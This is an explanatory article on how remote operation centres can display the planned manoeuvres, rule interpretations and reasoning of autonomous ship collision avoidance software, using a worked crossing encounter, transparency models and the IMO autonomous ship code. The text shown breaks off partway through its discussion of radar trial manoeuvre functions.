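# Showing remote operators the planned manoeuvres and reasoning of autonomous collision avoidance

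## The operator's task and the system being supervised

An autonomous ship, which regulators call a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can navigate and avoid collisions without a person steering. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) expect such ships to need human supervision for the foreseeable future. Much of that supervision is moving ashore to remote operation centres, where people called operators monitor one or more ships and can take control.

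The ship's collision avoidance system is software that detects other vessels, judges the risk of collision, and chooses and carries out manoeuvres to avoid them. When it plans a change of course or speed, the operator has some minutes to judge whether the change is a good one. A display can help by showing where the ship will go, which vessels the system has detected, which collision rule it has applied and which manoeuvres it rejected. This information helps only if the operator can read it before the ship needs to turn.

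### Ships and remote operation centres in 2026

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the non-binding code took effect on 1 July, and the IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

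Japan has gone furthest in putting autonomous ships into commercial service. The 135-metre container ship *Genbu* passed the government's inspection as an autonomous ship on 28 January 2026 and entered regular service between Kobe and Tokyo two days later, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). Three other ships in the same programme have also passed, and two shore centres support them. People remain on board. In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), the programme's director, Satoru Kuwahara, describes the concept as an unmanned bridge on a manned ship, where the crew can step in when traffic is dense, the risk of collision is high or the system becomes unstable. The people ashore check the voyage remotely and support the crew but do not intervene in the automatic navigation, according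 to ITmedia's *自動運航船を“動く技術”から“使える技術”へ*.

The electric vessel *Marit* was built to cross Norway's Oslofjord without a crew, but Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that it still had two people aboard in mid-2026 while awaiting final approval. One chief engineer ashore already oversees three ships. The companies involved next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

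On *Genbu* and *Marit*, the navigator who would overrule the software is still on the ship, but some smaller vessels have no one aboard. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre survey vessel, received a Norwegian permit in October 2025 to work without a support vessel, according to Marine Technology News' *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (2025). However, people ashore operate her remotely, which is a different job from watching a ship that steers itself. Displays for approving an autonomous cargo ship's manoeuvres from shore are therefore mostly designs for a job that hardly anyone does yet.

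### What a navigator can know about another vessel

An operator with a background at sea will know three instruments. Radar with automatic plotting tracks each echo over successive sweeps and calculates the vessel's course and speed. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Its data are precise when it works, but many small craft carry no transmitter, and a faulty sensor on the sending ship gives every receiver wrong data. The electronic chart shows the ship's own position and route against depths and coastlines, usually with radar and AIS targets on top.

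The instruments use these data to calculate two numbers for each vessel. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the distance between two vessels when they are nearest to each other. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long the vessels will take to reach that point. The instruments calculate both numbers as if neither vessel will change course or speed.

In a simple encounter, own ship (the navigator's term for the ship they are in charge of) heads north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another vessel, the target, is 4 nautical miles east and 4 nautical miles north of own ship and heads west at 12 knots. The range is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66 nautical miles, and the target bears 045° (north-east).

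To find the closest approach, subtract own ship's velocity from the target's. Seen from own ship, the target moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots. It has 4 miles to cover in each direction, and at 12 knots each takes a third of an hour. Both gaps close at the same moment, so TCPA is 20 minutes and CPA is zero: if nobody acts, the ships collide. For any other encounter, write **r** for the target's position relative to own ship and **v** for its relative velocity:

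TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

CPA = | **r** + **v** × TCPA |

Here **r** = (4, 4) and **v** = (−12, −12), with east first and north second. **r** · **v** = −96 and **v** · **v** = 288, so the TCPA is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes, and the CPA is zero.

| Minutes from start | Own ship (east, north) | Target (east, north) | Range (nautical miles) | Bearing of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
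| 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 5.66 | 045° |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 4.24 | 045° |
| 10 | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 2.83 | 045° |
| 15 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 | 1.41 | 045° |
| 20 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | – |

The bearing stays constant while the range decreases, a sign of a collision course that navigators relied on long before radar. The calculated CPA is less precise than its decimals suggest. If own ship is making 11 knots instead of 12, the same formula gives a CPA of about a quarter of a mile in just under 21 minutes. An operator should read both "CPA 0.0" and "CPA 0.25" as roughly "very close".

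### The collision regulations

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, or COLREGs, lay down who must do what. Eight of the rules matter most for collision avoidance:

- **Rule 5, look-out.** Every vessel must keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, by hearing and by every other available means.
- **Rule 7, risk of collision.** Mariners must use all available means to decide whether a risk exists, and if in doubt must assume that it does. A bearing that does not appreciably change counts as a risk. Nobody may draw conclusions from scanty radar information.
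- **Rule 8, action to avoid collision.** A vessel must act in ample time and by a change large enough for the other vessel to notice, not by a string of small ones. With enough sea room, a change of course is usually better than a change of speed.
- **Rule 13, overtaking.** A vessel that comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam (the line straight out from her side) must keep clear, and may pass on either side.
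- **Rule 14, head-on.** Two power-driven vessels meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard (right) and pass port to port (left side to left side).
- **Rule 15, crossing.** When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on her starboard side keeps clear, and avoids passing ahead of the other if she can.
- **Rule 16, the give-way vessel.** The vessel that must keep clear, called the give-way vessel, must act early and substantially.
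- **Rule 17, the stand-on vessel.** The other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, must at first hold her course and speed. She may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing so, and must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

Rules 13 to 17 hold for vessels in sight of one another. In fog a separate rule applies, and neither vessel is stand-on.

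In the encounter above, own ship has the target on her starboard bow, so she is the give-way vessel and the target is the stand-on vessel. Other cases are less clear. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, point out that the rules were written for people and contain few figures. Rule 14 does not define "nearly" opposite courses, though court decisions suggest a margin of about 6° either way. The rules give no figures for "ample time" or "substantial". Whoever programs a collision avoidance system has to choose them, and an experienced operator may choose differently.

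### How the system works through an encounter

The software repeats one cycle while the ship is under way. It first combines radar, AIS and often camera data into a list of detected vessels, each with a position, course and speed. A vessel missing from this list is also missing from every later step, so an operator needs to see the list as well as the resulting manoeuvre.

Next it assesses the risk by predicting where each vessel will go, calculating CPA and TCPA, and sorting each encounter into a COLREGs category. Eriksen and colleagues sort encounters with a state machine, a program that puts each vessel in one of a few fixed categories and moves it to another only when set conditions hold. The conditions combine the geometry of the encounter with the distance and time to the closest approach.

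Then it chooses a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues used a common planner design called simulation-based model predictive control, which starts from a set of candidates, each a fixed change to the autopilot's course and speed. The planner simulates where own ship would go under each candidate and adds up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, departures from the intended route and speed, and changes from the course and speed chosen last time. It then picks the candidate with the lowest total.

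The running encounter shows why distance alone cannot settle the choice of manoeuvre. If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once, the CPA is 1.46 nautical miles after 15.8 minutes, and she passes behind the target. If she turns 30° to port instead, the CPA is the same but comes after 27.3 minutes, and she crosses ahead of the target. These figures ignore the time the ship takes to swing. A planner that compared only CPA would have no reason to prefer either turn. Rule 15 favours the turn to starboard, but the planner follows the rule only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the other penalties. Eriksen and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems that merely require a wider berth for manoeuvres that break the rules, because such a system will still break them if the berth is wide enough.

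Finally, the autopilot carries out the chosen manoeuvre, and the cycle starts again. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the ship follows the chosen trajectory for only five seconds before the planner runs again. The manoeuvre on an operator's screen is therefore the planner's latest choice, and it can change while the operator is reading it. The penalties on changing course and speed are there partly to stop the planner from switching back and forth between manoeuvres.

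Some systems divide the work between several planners. In Eriksen and colleagues' system, one layer plans the voyage around land, a second avoids other vessels under the COLREGs, and a third handles emergencies. When own ship is the stand-on vessel, the second layer holds course and speed, as Rule 17 requires. The third has no such restriction and will turn if the other vessel comes close enough. On a screen that shows only the current plan, the ship appears to do nothing for several minutes and then turn abruptly. Both phases are correct, but an operator who does not know about the hand-over between layers might well intervene while the ship is holding course and speed.

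### Approve or take over

When the system proposes a manoeuvre, Jose and colleagues have the operator either approve it or take control of the ship. Another arrangement lets the system go ahead unless the operator steps in. The difference matters most when the operator does not respond. A system that needs approval then leaves own ship on her collision course, unless the designers have provided a fallback, while a system that can act without approval makes the turn, even if it is in the wrong direction.

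Either way, the operator has less time than the TCPA suggests. Suppose the system plans to turn when the target is 3 nautical miles away. In the example encounter the vessels close at 17 knots, so the operator has a little over nine minutes between first detection at 5.66 nautical miles and the turn. The operator must notice the alert, find the target, work out who gives way and compare the plan with what a good navigator would do. An operator who disagrees must also devise another manoeuvre and carry it out over a communications link. If the operator takes over late, the target's crew may already have seen own ship begin to turn, and reversing the turn would send the kind of confusing signal that Rule 8 is meant to prevent.

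All of this is harder when watching automation than when doing the job by hand. An officer who steers the ship learns the traffic gradually, one vessel at a time, and updates that knowledge with each decision. An operator who watches a system that is nearly always right does not have to do this and may know little about the traffic when an alert comes, a problem human factors researchers call being out of the loop. The operator ashore also lacks the view from the bridge windows and the feel of the ship. If the operator steps in under the conditions that Kuwahara lists for the crew, they take over in dense traffic or with a faltering system, after hours with little to do. When a system has long been reliable, people also begin to approve its plans out of habit. People who distrust the system make the opposite mistake and take over from a plan that was better than theirs.

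### Situation awareness, workload and transparency

Researchers say the out-of-the-loop operator lacks situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, such as a vessel to the north-east heading west. Level 2 is understanding what it means, for example that the vessel is on a collision course and own ship must give way. Level 3 is projecting what will happen, for example that both ships will be in the same place in 20 minutes. Jose and colleagues add that the operator needs this awareness of the system as well as of the traffic. An operator can understand the encounter and still not know that the software has missed the other vessel or treated it as an overtaking vessel.

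Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Reading a display uses the same capacity as judging the traffic, so every symbol a designer adds to support awareness also increases workload. The increase is small when one vessel is near and larger when there are six, which is also when the operator most needs help.

Transparency means showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Jose and colleagues, following the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, limit the term to information about what the system perceives and is doing now, and call the reasons behind its actions explainability. Research on ship displays often uses "transparency" to cover both. An operator deciding whether to approve a turn needs both kinds of information.

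In the running example, a transparent display would answer the first question with the target's track and the encounter type the system has assigned, a crossing in which own ship gives way. It would answer the second with the CPA of zero in 20 minutes and Rule 15, which together explain why own ship must turn and why she should pass behind the target. It would answer the third with the planned manoeuvre, including when the turn starts, how far the ship turns and when she returns to her route. This plan holds only until the planner runs again.

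## Working out what the operator needs to know

To show what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, a designer must first list specific items of information, such as the target's speed or the rule the system has applied. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV (a Norwegian classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and checks that they meet them), drew up such a list with his colleagues by studying how navigators avoid collisions today. They then had to sort the list, because an operator with a few minutes to decide cannot read all of it.

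### The task analysis

The group used goal-directed task analysis, a method for finding out what a person must know to do a job. The analyst lists the person's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, the tasks that lead to each decision, and the information each task needs. The analyst leaves current instruments out of the analysis as far as possible. For example, a navigator needs to know whether the target's bearing is changing, regardless of whether a compass or a radar provides the answer.

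For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe drew on the COLREGs and on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators at their workplace. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) also lists ship procedures, case studies and sample traffic situations among the sources, and experts checked the result in workshops. The group published the analysis in *Safety Science* in 2024. The sources complement one another because the COLREGs set out what navigators should do, observation shows what they actually do, and interviews bring out what they were thinking, which can't be observed.

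For the running encounter, the method gives something like this:

1. The goal is to pass the target at a safe distance and within the COLREGs.
2. The decisions are whether a risk of collision exists, which vessel must keep clear, when and which way own ship should turn, and whether the turn is working.
3. To judge the risk, the navigator follows the target's bearing for several minutes, reads off the CPA and TCPA, and compares the radar with AIS.
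4. Those tasks need the target's position, course and speed, any change in its bearing, the CPA and TCPA, and the age of the data.

To judge whether the turn is working, the operator needs to know how the target's bearing should change after the turn, as well as how it is changing now. A designer could easily leave the expected change off the list. If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once, the target's bearing moves from 045° to 039° after five minutes and to 024° after ten, ignoring the time own ship takes to swing. A navigator who expects that change can confirm the manoeuvre from the bearing alone.

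Sharma used the same method for conventional navigation, interviewing seven experienced navigators and drawing on three other experts. Samples of seven or eleven are reasonable for an inventory of needs, since later interviews mostly repeat earlier ones, but they are too small to show how needs differ between, say, a ferry officer on a short crossing and the master of a loaded tanker.

### From navigator to supervisor

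Navigators now work out the collision risk and carry out the manoeuvre themselves, using radar, AIS and the electronic chart. Van de Merwe's group compared this baseline with a job in which the software does both and the person monitors it.

A remote operator has less to do than a navigator but needs more information. Most of the navigator's questions still apply, and the operator also has to understand how the software has interpreted the traffic. In the running encounter, both need to know whether the target is on a collision course, but the operator also needs to know whether the system has detected this. Instead of deciding to turn to starboard, as the navigator would, the operator finds out which way the system plans to turn and compares that with what they would have done.

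Remote operators need some information that is not on the navigator's list. They must know when the system is due to act, because they have to step in before then. They must also know whether the radar and AIS are working on a ship they cannot see. They are free of some other tasks only while all goes well. An operator who takes over is doing the navigator's job and needs everything on the navigator's list, including how the ship handles at her present speed and load.

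This half of the analysis is less well supported than the other. The 11 navigators could show an observer how they avoid collisions, but the job ashore hardly exists yet, so the researchers had to infer most of its demands. Such inference can miss needs that arise only because software is steering. For example, when one planner hands over to another in the layered system of Eriksen and colleagues, the operator needs to know which is in charge, a question that would not occur to a navigator on a conventional bridge.

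One way to check the list is to start from what could go wrong. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019) examined the tasks of operators in an onshore control centre and how they might fail at them. An operator who takes over unnecessarily while own ship is correctly standing on has failed because they did not know that the system intended to hold course. That intention belongs on the list even if no navigator asked for it.

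Van de Merwe leaves several questions about the new job open, including how an operator would detect that a ship has left the conditions its system was designed for, or whether the system should report it. He also asks how anyone can know whether the person or the software performs better in a given encounter. More information about the plan only partly helps with that question, because the operator would also need to know how well the system has done in similar encounters.

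### What the list contains

The best view of the finished list comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. They divided it into three groups and then laid the items over a radar picture:

- Decisions and planned actions: the current and next course and speed, the planned track for the next 18 minutes, and whether own ship intends to give way.
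- The analysis behind them: which vessels the system considers relevant, which one poses the greatest risk, the type of encounter, the type of vessel, where own ship has room to manoeuvre, and the factors behind the choice of a safe speed.
- The inputs: every vessel the system has detected, a first classification of each, and the state of the sensors.

The item about safe speed is an information requirement that follows from a legal duty. Rule 6 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to proceed at a safe speed and lists factors to consider, such as visibility, traffic density and the ship's stopping distance. A navigator on the bridge judges these partly by looking out of the window. A remote operator cannot do that, so if the software assumes good visibility in a fog bank, the operator will find out only if the display shows the assumed visibility.

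Two independent navigators, with an average of 12 years' experience, then reviewed five traffic situations that included these groups of information. The researchers asked them to describe aloud how the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. Operators likewise have to understand the software's plan before judging it. The comments led to corrections and additions, but two reviewers can only catch faults in wording and symbols and cannot establish that the list is complete.

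### The SAT model

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed one way to sort such a list, to help soldiers understand the robots they supervise. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model, which adapts the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the current state, goals and proposed actions of the agent, meaning a robot or piece of software that acts with some independence. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

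The levels of the SAT model are separate kinds of information, and an operator may do without some of them. The levels of situation awareness, which they resemble, build on one another, though, because nobody can project where a vessel will go without first perceiving it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning (level 2). In the running example, the operator would see a 30° turn to starboard and a CPA of 1.46 nautical miles.

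The group's later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), applies the levels to a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At level 1 the soldier sees the robot's location, its goal, its resources and what it perceives of the squad and the surroundings. Level 2 adds the main reason for its current plan, such as saving time. Level 3 adds the predicted use of resources and the time of arrival. The levels overlap even here, because the level 1 display includes the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which by the definitions should belong to level 2.

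Chen and colleagues designed the model to make trust match reliability, so an operator who can see an unreliable system at work should trust it less. They distinguish five outcomes, which fit the choice between approving a plan and taking over. If the plan is good, the operator can rightly accept it or wrongly override it. If the plan is bad, the operator can wrongly accept it, override it with a better one, or override it with another bad one. The last outcome matters at sea, where an operator who correctly rejects a late turn to starboard may order a turn to port that takes own ship across the target's bow. To avoid this, the operator needs information about the alternatives as well as the plan.

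They also concede that workload should rise as levels are added, though the software can offset some of the increase by doing calculations that operators would otherwise do in their heads. For example, it can calculate the CPA after the planned turn, which few people could work out from the two courses in the time available.

### The four-stage model

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the other model in 2000 to help designers choose how far to automate each stage of a task. Its four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Van de Merwe instead used the model to decide which information from each automated stage the operator should see. For ships, he calls the stages condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control. Detection produces a set of detected objects, analysis produces a picture of the risk,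 and planning produces a set of actions for action control to carry out.

The stages follow the cycle that a collision avoidance system already runs through, so the designer can ask the engineers for the output of each part of the software, and the operator can trace an error to its source. If own ship fails to turn in the running example, the system may have missed the target, misclassified the encounter as overtaking, chosen a poor manoeuvre, or ordered the correct turn but got no response from the rudder. The remedy depends on the cause, since a different course order from shore would not help with a rudder fault.

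The following table sorts the information in the running encounter by both models.

| Information in the running encounter | Four-stage model | SAT model |
|---|---|---|
| Target 4 miles east and 4 north, heading west at 12 knots | Condition detection | Level 1 |
| Radar and AIS both working | Condition detection | Level 1 |
| CPA 0 in 20 minutes if neither vessel acts | Condition analysis | Level 2 or 3 |
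| Crossing encounter, own ship gives way under Rule 15 | Condition analysis | Level 2 |
| Room to turn to starboard | Condition analysis | Level 2 |
| Planned manoeuvre: 30° to starboard | Action planning | Level 1 |
| A turn to port would take own ship ahead of the target | Action planning | Level 2 |
| Predicted trajectory, with a CPA of 1.46 miles after 15.8 minutes | Action planning | Level 3 |
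| The prediction fails if the target also turns | Action planning | Level 3 |
| Own ship has begun to turn | Action control | Level 1 |

The two models differ most at level 1 of the SAT model, which includes the target, the sensors, the planned turn and the turn in progress. These belong to three different stages of the four-stage model. Conversely, the action planning stage includes the plan, the reason for rejecting a turn to port and the expected result, which are at three different SAT levels. The original CPA is hard to place in the SAT model because it is a projection, which suggests level 3, but also the reason for turning, which suggests level 2. In the four-stage model it clearly belongs to condition analysis, because that part of the software calculates it.

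The difference affects what a display shows first and how to interpret experiments on either model. Adding level 2 of the SAT model gives the operator the applicable rule together with the reasons against turning to port, whereas adding the condition analysis stage gives the rule without those reasons. If an experiment finds that one addition helps, the finding may not apply to the other.

The four-stage model is probably the better basis for checking a collision avoidance plan, because it shows where an error came from. The SAT model has the advantage of treating uncertainty as information the operator needs in its own right, and of separating the plan from its expected outcome, since an operator might accept one and doubt the other. The four-stage model is vague on both points.

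Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force psychologist whose work Chen and colleagues used in building their model, proposed a third scheme in 2013. He divided what a robot should convey about itself into its intentions, its task, its analysis and its surroundings, which overlaps heavily with the other two schemes. Unlike them, his scheme also covers what the person should know about the robot's understanding of them and of the division of work between them. For a remote operator, the equivalent is seeing whether the system has registered an approval or is still waiting for one. If the operator thinks the software is in charge after it has handed over control, nobody may be steering own ship. The later SAT paper similarly extends Chen and colleagues' model to communication in both directions.

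### Starting from the decision

Software works from inputs to a decision, but van de Merwe and colleagues arrange the information for the operator in the reverse order. They assume that an operator would want to know, at the least, whether the system can avoid the collision. The first transparency layer (a group of display elements that designers can add or remove as a unit) therefore contains the system's decisions and planned actions. The next layer contains the analysis behind them, and the last contains the inputs. Action control has no layer of its own, on the grounds that the system only executes at that stage and processes no information.

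Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, define the same minimum, with further layers that show the internal reasoning. This order makes sense for someone who must approve or reject a plan. In the running encounter, an operator who first sees a turn to starboard behind the target, and would have done the same, can stop reading. Chen and colleagues reach a similar answer for people under time pressure, but also ask for the predicted outcome. Van de Merwe and colleagues include the planned track in their minimum layer but mention no predicted passing distance. Adding the CPA expected if the ship carries out the plan would answer their starting question more directly.

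The order works less well when the fault lies in the inputs. Suppose the system plans a turn to starboard but has not detected a small fishing boat without AIS on own ship's new track. The first layer then shows a sensible turn, and the second correctly shows a crossing encounter under Rule 15. Neither gives the operator a reason to look further. Even in the layer of inputs, the boat is simply missing, and the operator can notice this only by comparing that layer with another picture of the traffic.

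The radar picture beneath the group's layers can help operators spot some undetected vessels. In the full version, the software marks every vessel it has detected, so an unmarked echo is a vessel it has missed. This check works only when the input layer is on and the radar has picked up the boat. It would therefore be safer to move the marks into the minimum layer and leave the sensor details and classifications where they are. Seeing the planned manoeuvre first may also make operators less inclined to look for reasons against it, but only an experiment with faulty plans can settle whether it does.

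### Transparency and explainability

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, distinguishes transparency from explainability, and Jose and colleagues later do the same. Transparency supports the operator's situation awareness during the current encounter. Explanations look back at how the system reached a decision, and mainly help the operator build a mental model, a lasting understanding of how the system works, what it does well and where it fails. Van de Merwe draws on Endsley's work when he distinguishes understanding a system's performance in general from understanding its performance in a particular context.

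The distinction helps a designer decide when to give a reason. During an encounter, an operator can use a short message such as "crossing, give way, turning 30° to starboard". An account of how the planner weighed collision risk against delay and departure from the route is hard to absorb in the nine minutes or so before the turn. In training, or in a replay after the watch, the same account would help the operator predict what the system will do next time.

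However, the two kinds of information depend on each other. The label "Rule 15" is a sufficient reason only for an operator who knows the rule and how the software applies it. An operator with a poor mental model will need more explanation during the encounter, when there is least time for it. The SAT model and van de Merwe's layers both include reasons in transparency, so a designer who follows either must decide separately which reasons can wait. A good test is whether the reason could change the operator's answer. The encounter type could, because the plan will be wrong if the software misclassifies the encounter, but the exact weight on fuel consumption almost never could.

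### What the models leave open

Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that their task analysis identifies which information should be available, but not how much of it to show, in what form, or when. Showing everything at once would probably overload the operator, while showing only one or two isolated items would not fully explain the reasoning. The four-stage model puts the list in order but does not show which stage matters most, so the group needed a separate argument for beginning with the decision.

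The SAT model also doesn't specify what form a display should take. For that, Chen and colleagues turned to other research, including ecological interface design, which maps abstract properties onto things people can see directly, such as the thickness or angle of a line. A table of numbers containing the right items would meet the requirements of both models. For the example encounter, such a table might list two courses, two speeds, a range, a bearing and a CPA, and leave the operator to imagine the geometry.

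Van de Merwe cites three of Endsley's cautions about transparency. Useful information can get lost in the noise, a display may fail to integrate it, and it has little effect if the operator has no means of control. For example, an operator who can only approve the whole plan or take over the whole ship gains little from learning that the turn should be 40° rather than 30°. A control for adjusting the turn would make the same information valuable. The list of information the operator needs therefore has to be drawn up together with the list of available actions.

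Operators' information needs also change with the situation, and the design of SEAMLESS, an autonomous shipping project, is based on this assumption. According to Krogness, its shore crews normally see only the most critical information on each ship, so that they can monitor several at once. When a ship runs into trouble, the system alerts the crew and rearranges their screens to give a full overview. If several ships have trouble at the same time, another crew takes over some of the responsibility. A task analysis of one encounter on one ship would not reveal the need for this hand-over or the information the second crew would require.

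The software may also be unable to supply the information on the list. Navigators reason about encounter types and rules, so a task analysis based on them will include the rule that the system has applied. Eriksen and colleagues' state machine can supply that rule, but Jose and colleagues' planner weighs the rules against its other penalties. If the planner chooses a turn to starboard mainly because it causes less delay, the label "Rule 15" correctly describes the encounter but misleads the operator about the reason for the turn. The designer must either build the display around the actual calculation, which operators may find hard to read, or choose a planner whose reasoning resembles a navigator's.

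### The IMO code and DNV's guidance

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for autonomous ships as resolution MSC.595(111). The code is not yet binding, so its provisions use "should" throughout. Cyprus Mail reports that the committee expects to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a period of gathering experience, and to resume work on a binding version in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030.

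IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* calls for human oversight and control of autonomous functions, with effective collaboration between people and systems. One provision on system design covers transparency, and another on software covers both transparency and explainability. Separate parts cover alerts and overriding the automation. The code is goal-based and aims to be technology-neutral, so it allows different display designs. Anyone seeking approval for a ship must satisfy the flag state (the country where it is registered) that it is as safe as a conventional ship.

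Its definitions resemble the research models. A "control action" means acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action, which are the stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The definition of situational awareness uses the usual three levels but extends them to the condition of all relevant systems. By that definition, an operator who sees the target and its CPA but does not know that the AIS receiver has failed lacks situational awareness. A display for an ongoing encounter would therefore have to show both the traffic and the state of the equipment.

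The code also bears on van de Merwe's question about detecting that a system has left the conditions it was designed for. IMO says the system itself should be able to detect this. The operator then needs to see the result before the collision avoidance system proposes a manoeuvre based on conditions that no longer hold. If the ship as a whole leaves its approved operating limits, it should enter a predefined fallback state. An operator deciding whether to step in would want to know which fallback applies, since slowing down and holding course lead to very different encounters.

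Approval also covers the number of ships per operator. If a flag state has approved a remote operation centre for one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. Information that an operator can comfortably read for one ship may be too much for two. The record accompanying the certificate must summarise how tasks are allocated. A designer could use that summary to check that the display shows the operator at least one item for each stage the software performs.

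Van de Merwe cites DNV's 2018 guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships, CG-0264, alongside the 2000 paper as a framework for dividing each ship function into detection, analysis, planning and control, and for assigning each step to a person or a system. In the running encounter, a designer might give detection, analysis and planning to the software and require a person's approval before control begins. The operator would then need the results of the first three steps in time to refuse the turn. If the software is also allowed to begin the turn without approval, the operator needs a warning of when it will do so and a way to stop it.

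## Drawing the planned manoeuvre

The operator has to see a planned turn on the screen before they can refuse it. The planner represents the plan numerically, as a new course, a new speed and a series of future positions called the predicted trajectory. Designers draw this trajectory over the radar picture or the electronic chart in several ways, each of which omits some information.

### Forms of display

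Navigators know the velocity vector from radar. It is a straight line from a vessel's symbol in the direction she is moving, and it is longer for faster vessels. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995), the navigator should be able to change the number of minutes the vectors cover, and the screen should show the number in use. At 12 knots a six-minute vector is 1.2 nautical miles long. A vector only extends the present motion, so it cannot show a turn that has not begun. In the running encounter, own ship's vector points north until she turns, whatever manoeuvre is planned.

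Designers therefore add a drawing of the plan. One option is a track marked at fixed time intervals, such as every six minutes. Jose and colleagues instead used dots spaced in proportion to speed, and drew each target's predicted path as dots in that target's colour. Another option is a route, drawn as a line through the waypoints where the ship is due to change course. Madsen and others showed seven deck officer students a suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line on a second electronic chart, with no further explanation. A line of text can give the next course and speed as numbers.

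The forms differ most when the system plans to slow down. If own ship drops from 12 knots to 6 at once and holds her course, the target passes ahead of her and the CPA is 1.79 nautical miles after 24 minutes, ignoring the time she takes to lose speed. That is farther than with the 30° turn, but her path over the chart does not change.

| Form | Turning 30° to starboard | Slowing from 12 knots to 6 |
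|---|---|---|
| Six-minute velocity vector | Points north until own ship turns | Shortens only as she slows |
| Track in six-minute steps | Bends to starboard, marks 1.2 miles apart | Stays straight, marks 0.6 miles apart |
| Dots spaced by speed | Bends to starboard, spacing unchanged | Stays straight, dots at half the spacing |
| Route with waypoints | New leg on 030° | No change |
| Text line | Next course 030°, speed 12 | Next course 000°, speed 6 |

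If the planned track is drawn as a line without times, an operator also cannot tell whether the ships will collide or pass safely where their tracks cross. After the 30° turn, own ship's planned track crosses the target's track 2.3 miles east and 4 miles north of own ship's starting point. The manoeuvre is safe because the target passes that point after about 8 minutes and own ship after 23.

Radar handles timing with relative vectors, which show each target's movement as seen from own ship. The relative vector of a target on a collision course points straight at own ship. If it points to one side, the CPA is the distance by which the extended vector misses own ship. IMO requires radars that display vectors to offer both relative vectors and true vectors, which show movement over the ground or through the water. A planned track on a chart shows true movement, so the designer has to show the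 timing another way, with matching time marks on both tracks or a marker where each ship will be at the closest approach.

### Van de Merwe's minimum layer

Van de Merwe and colleagues combined three of these forms in the layer they propose as the minimum. Their example is a head-on encounter on a radar screen with own ship in the centre. A line shows the ship's planned track for the next three steps, each one vector length (six minutes) long. The label "GW" means the plan is to give way. Text to the left of the radar picture gives the current and next course and speed, so the operator can see that the system is about to turn 12° to starboard.

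The text matters because a 12° turn is hard to read from a line. At 12 knots, the turn moves the end of the first step only a quarter of a mile sideways, about a twenty-fourth of the distance from the centre to the edge of a radar picture with a 6-mile radius. The other crew will also find the turn hard to see, and an operator who reads "12°" can ask whether it is large enough to satisfy Rule 8. The "GW" label helps because ships also turn at waypoints, and a track that bends for traffic looks the same as one that follows a bend in the channel. The label shows the operator that the system is turning for another vessel, but the operator needs the next layer to learn which one.

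The length of the track is also a design choice, and 18 minutes suits some manoeuvres better than others. In the running encounter, the closest approach after an immediate turn to starboard comes within the 18 minutes. After an equal turn to port, it comes at 27.3 minutes. The ships are still 2.4 miles apart and closing when the port track ends, so the worse manoeuvre would appear to leave a comfortable distance. A track that always ran past the closest approach would avoid this, but the line would be longer and its far end less certain.

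### The trial manoeuvre

For decades, navigators have drawn manoeuvres before making them. The radar plotting aids covered by IMO's 1995 standards have a trial manoeuvre function. The navigator enters a course and speed, with or without a delay before the change, and the radar simulates the effect on every tracked target while continuing to track the real traffic. A symbol has to mark the simulation, because a navigator who mistook it for the actual picture might believe the danger had passed.

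The manual for Furuno's FAR-2107 radar describes two versions of the simulation. The dynamic version shows the ships' successive positions. The static version shows only the final situation, so it leaves out the closest approach unless the simulation ends there.

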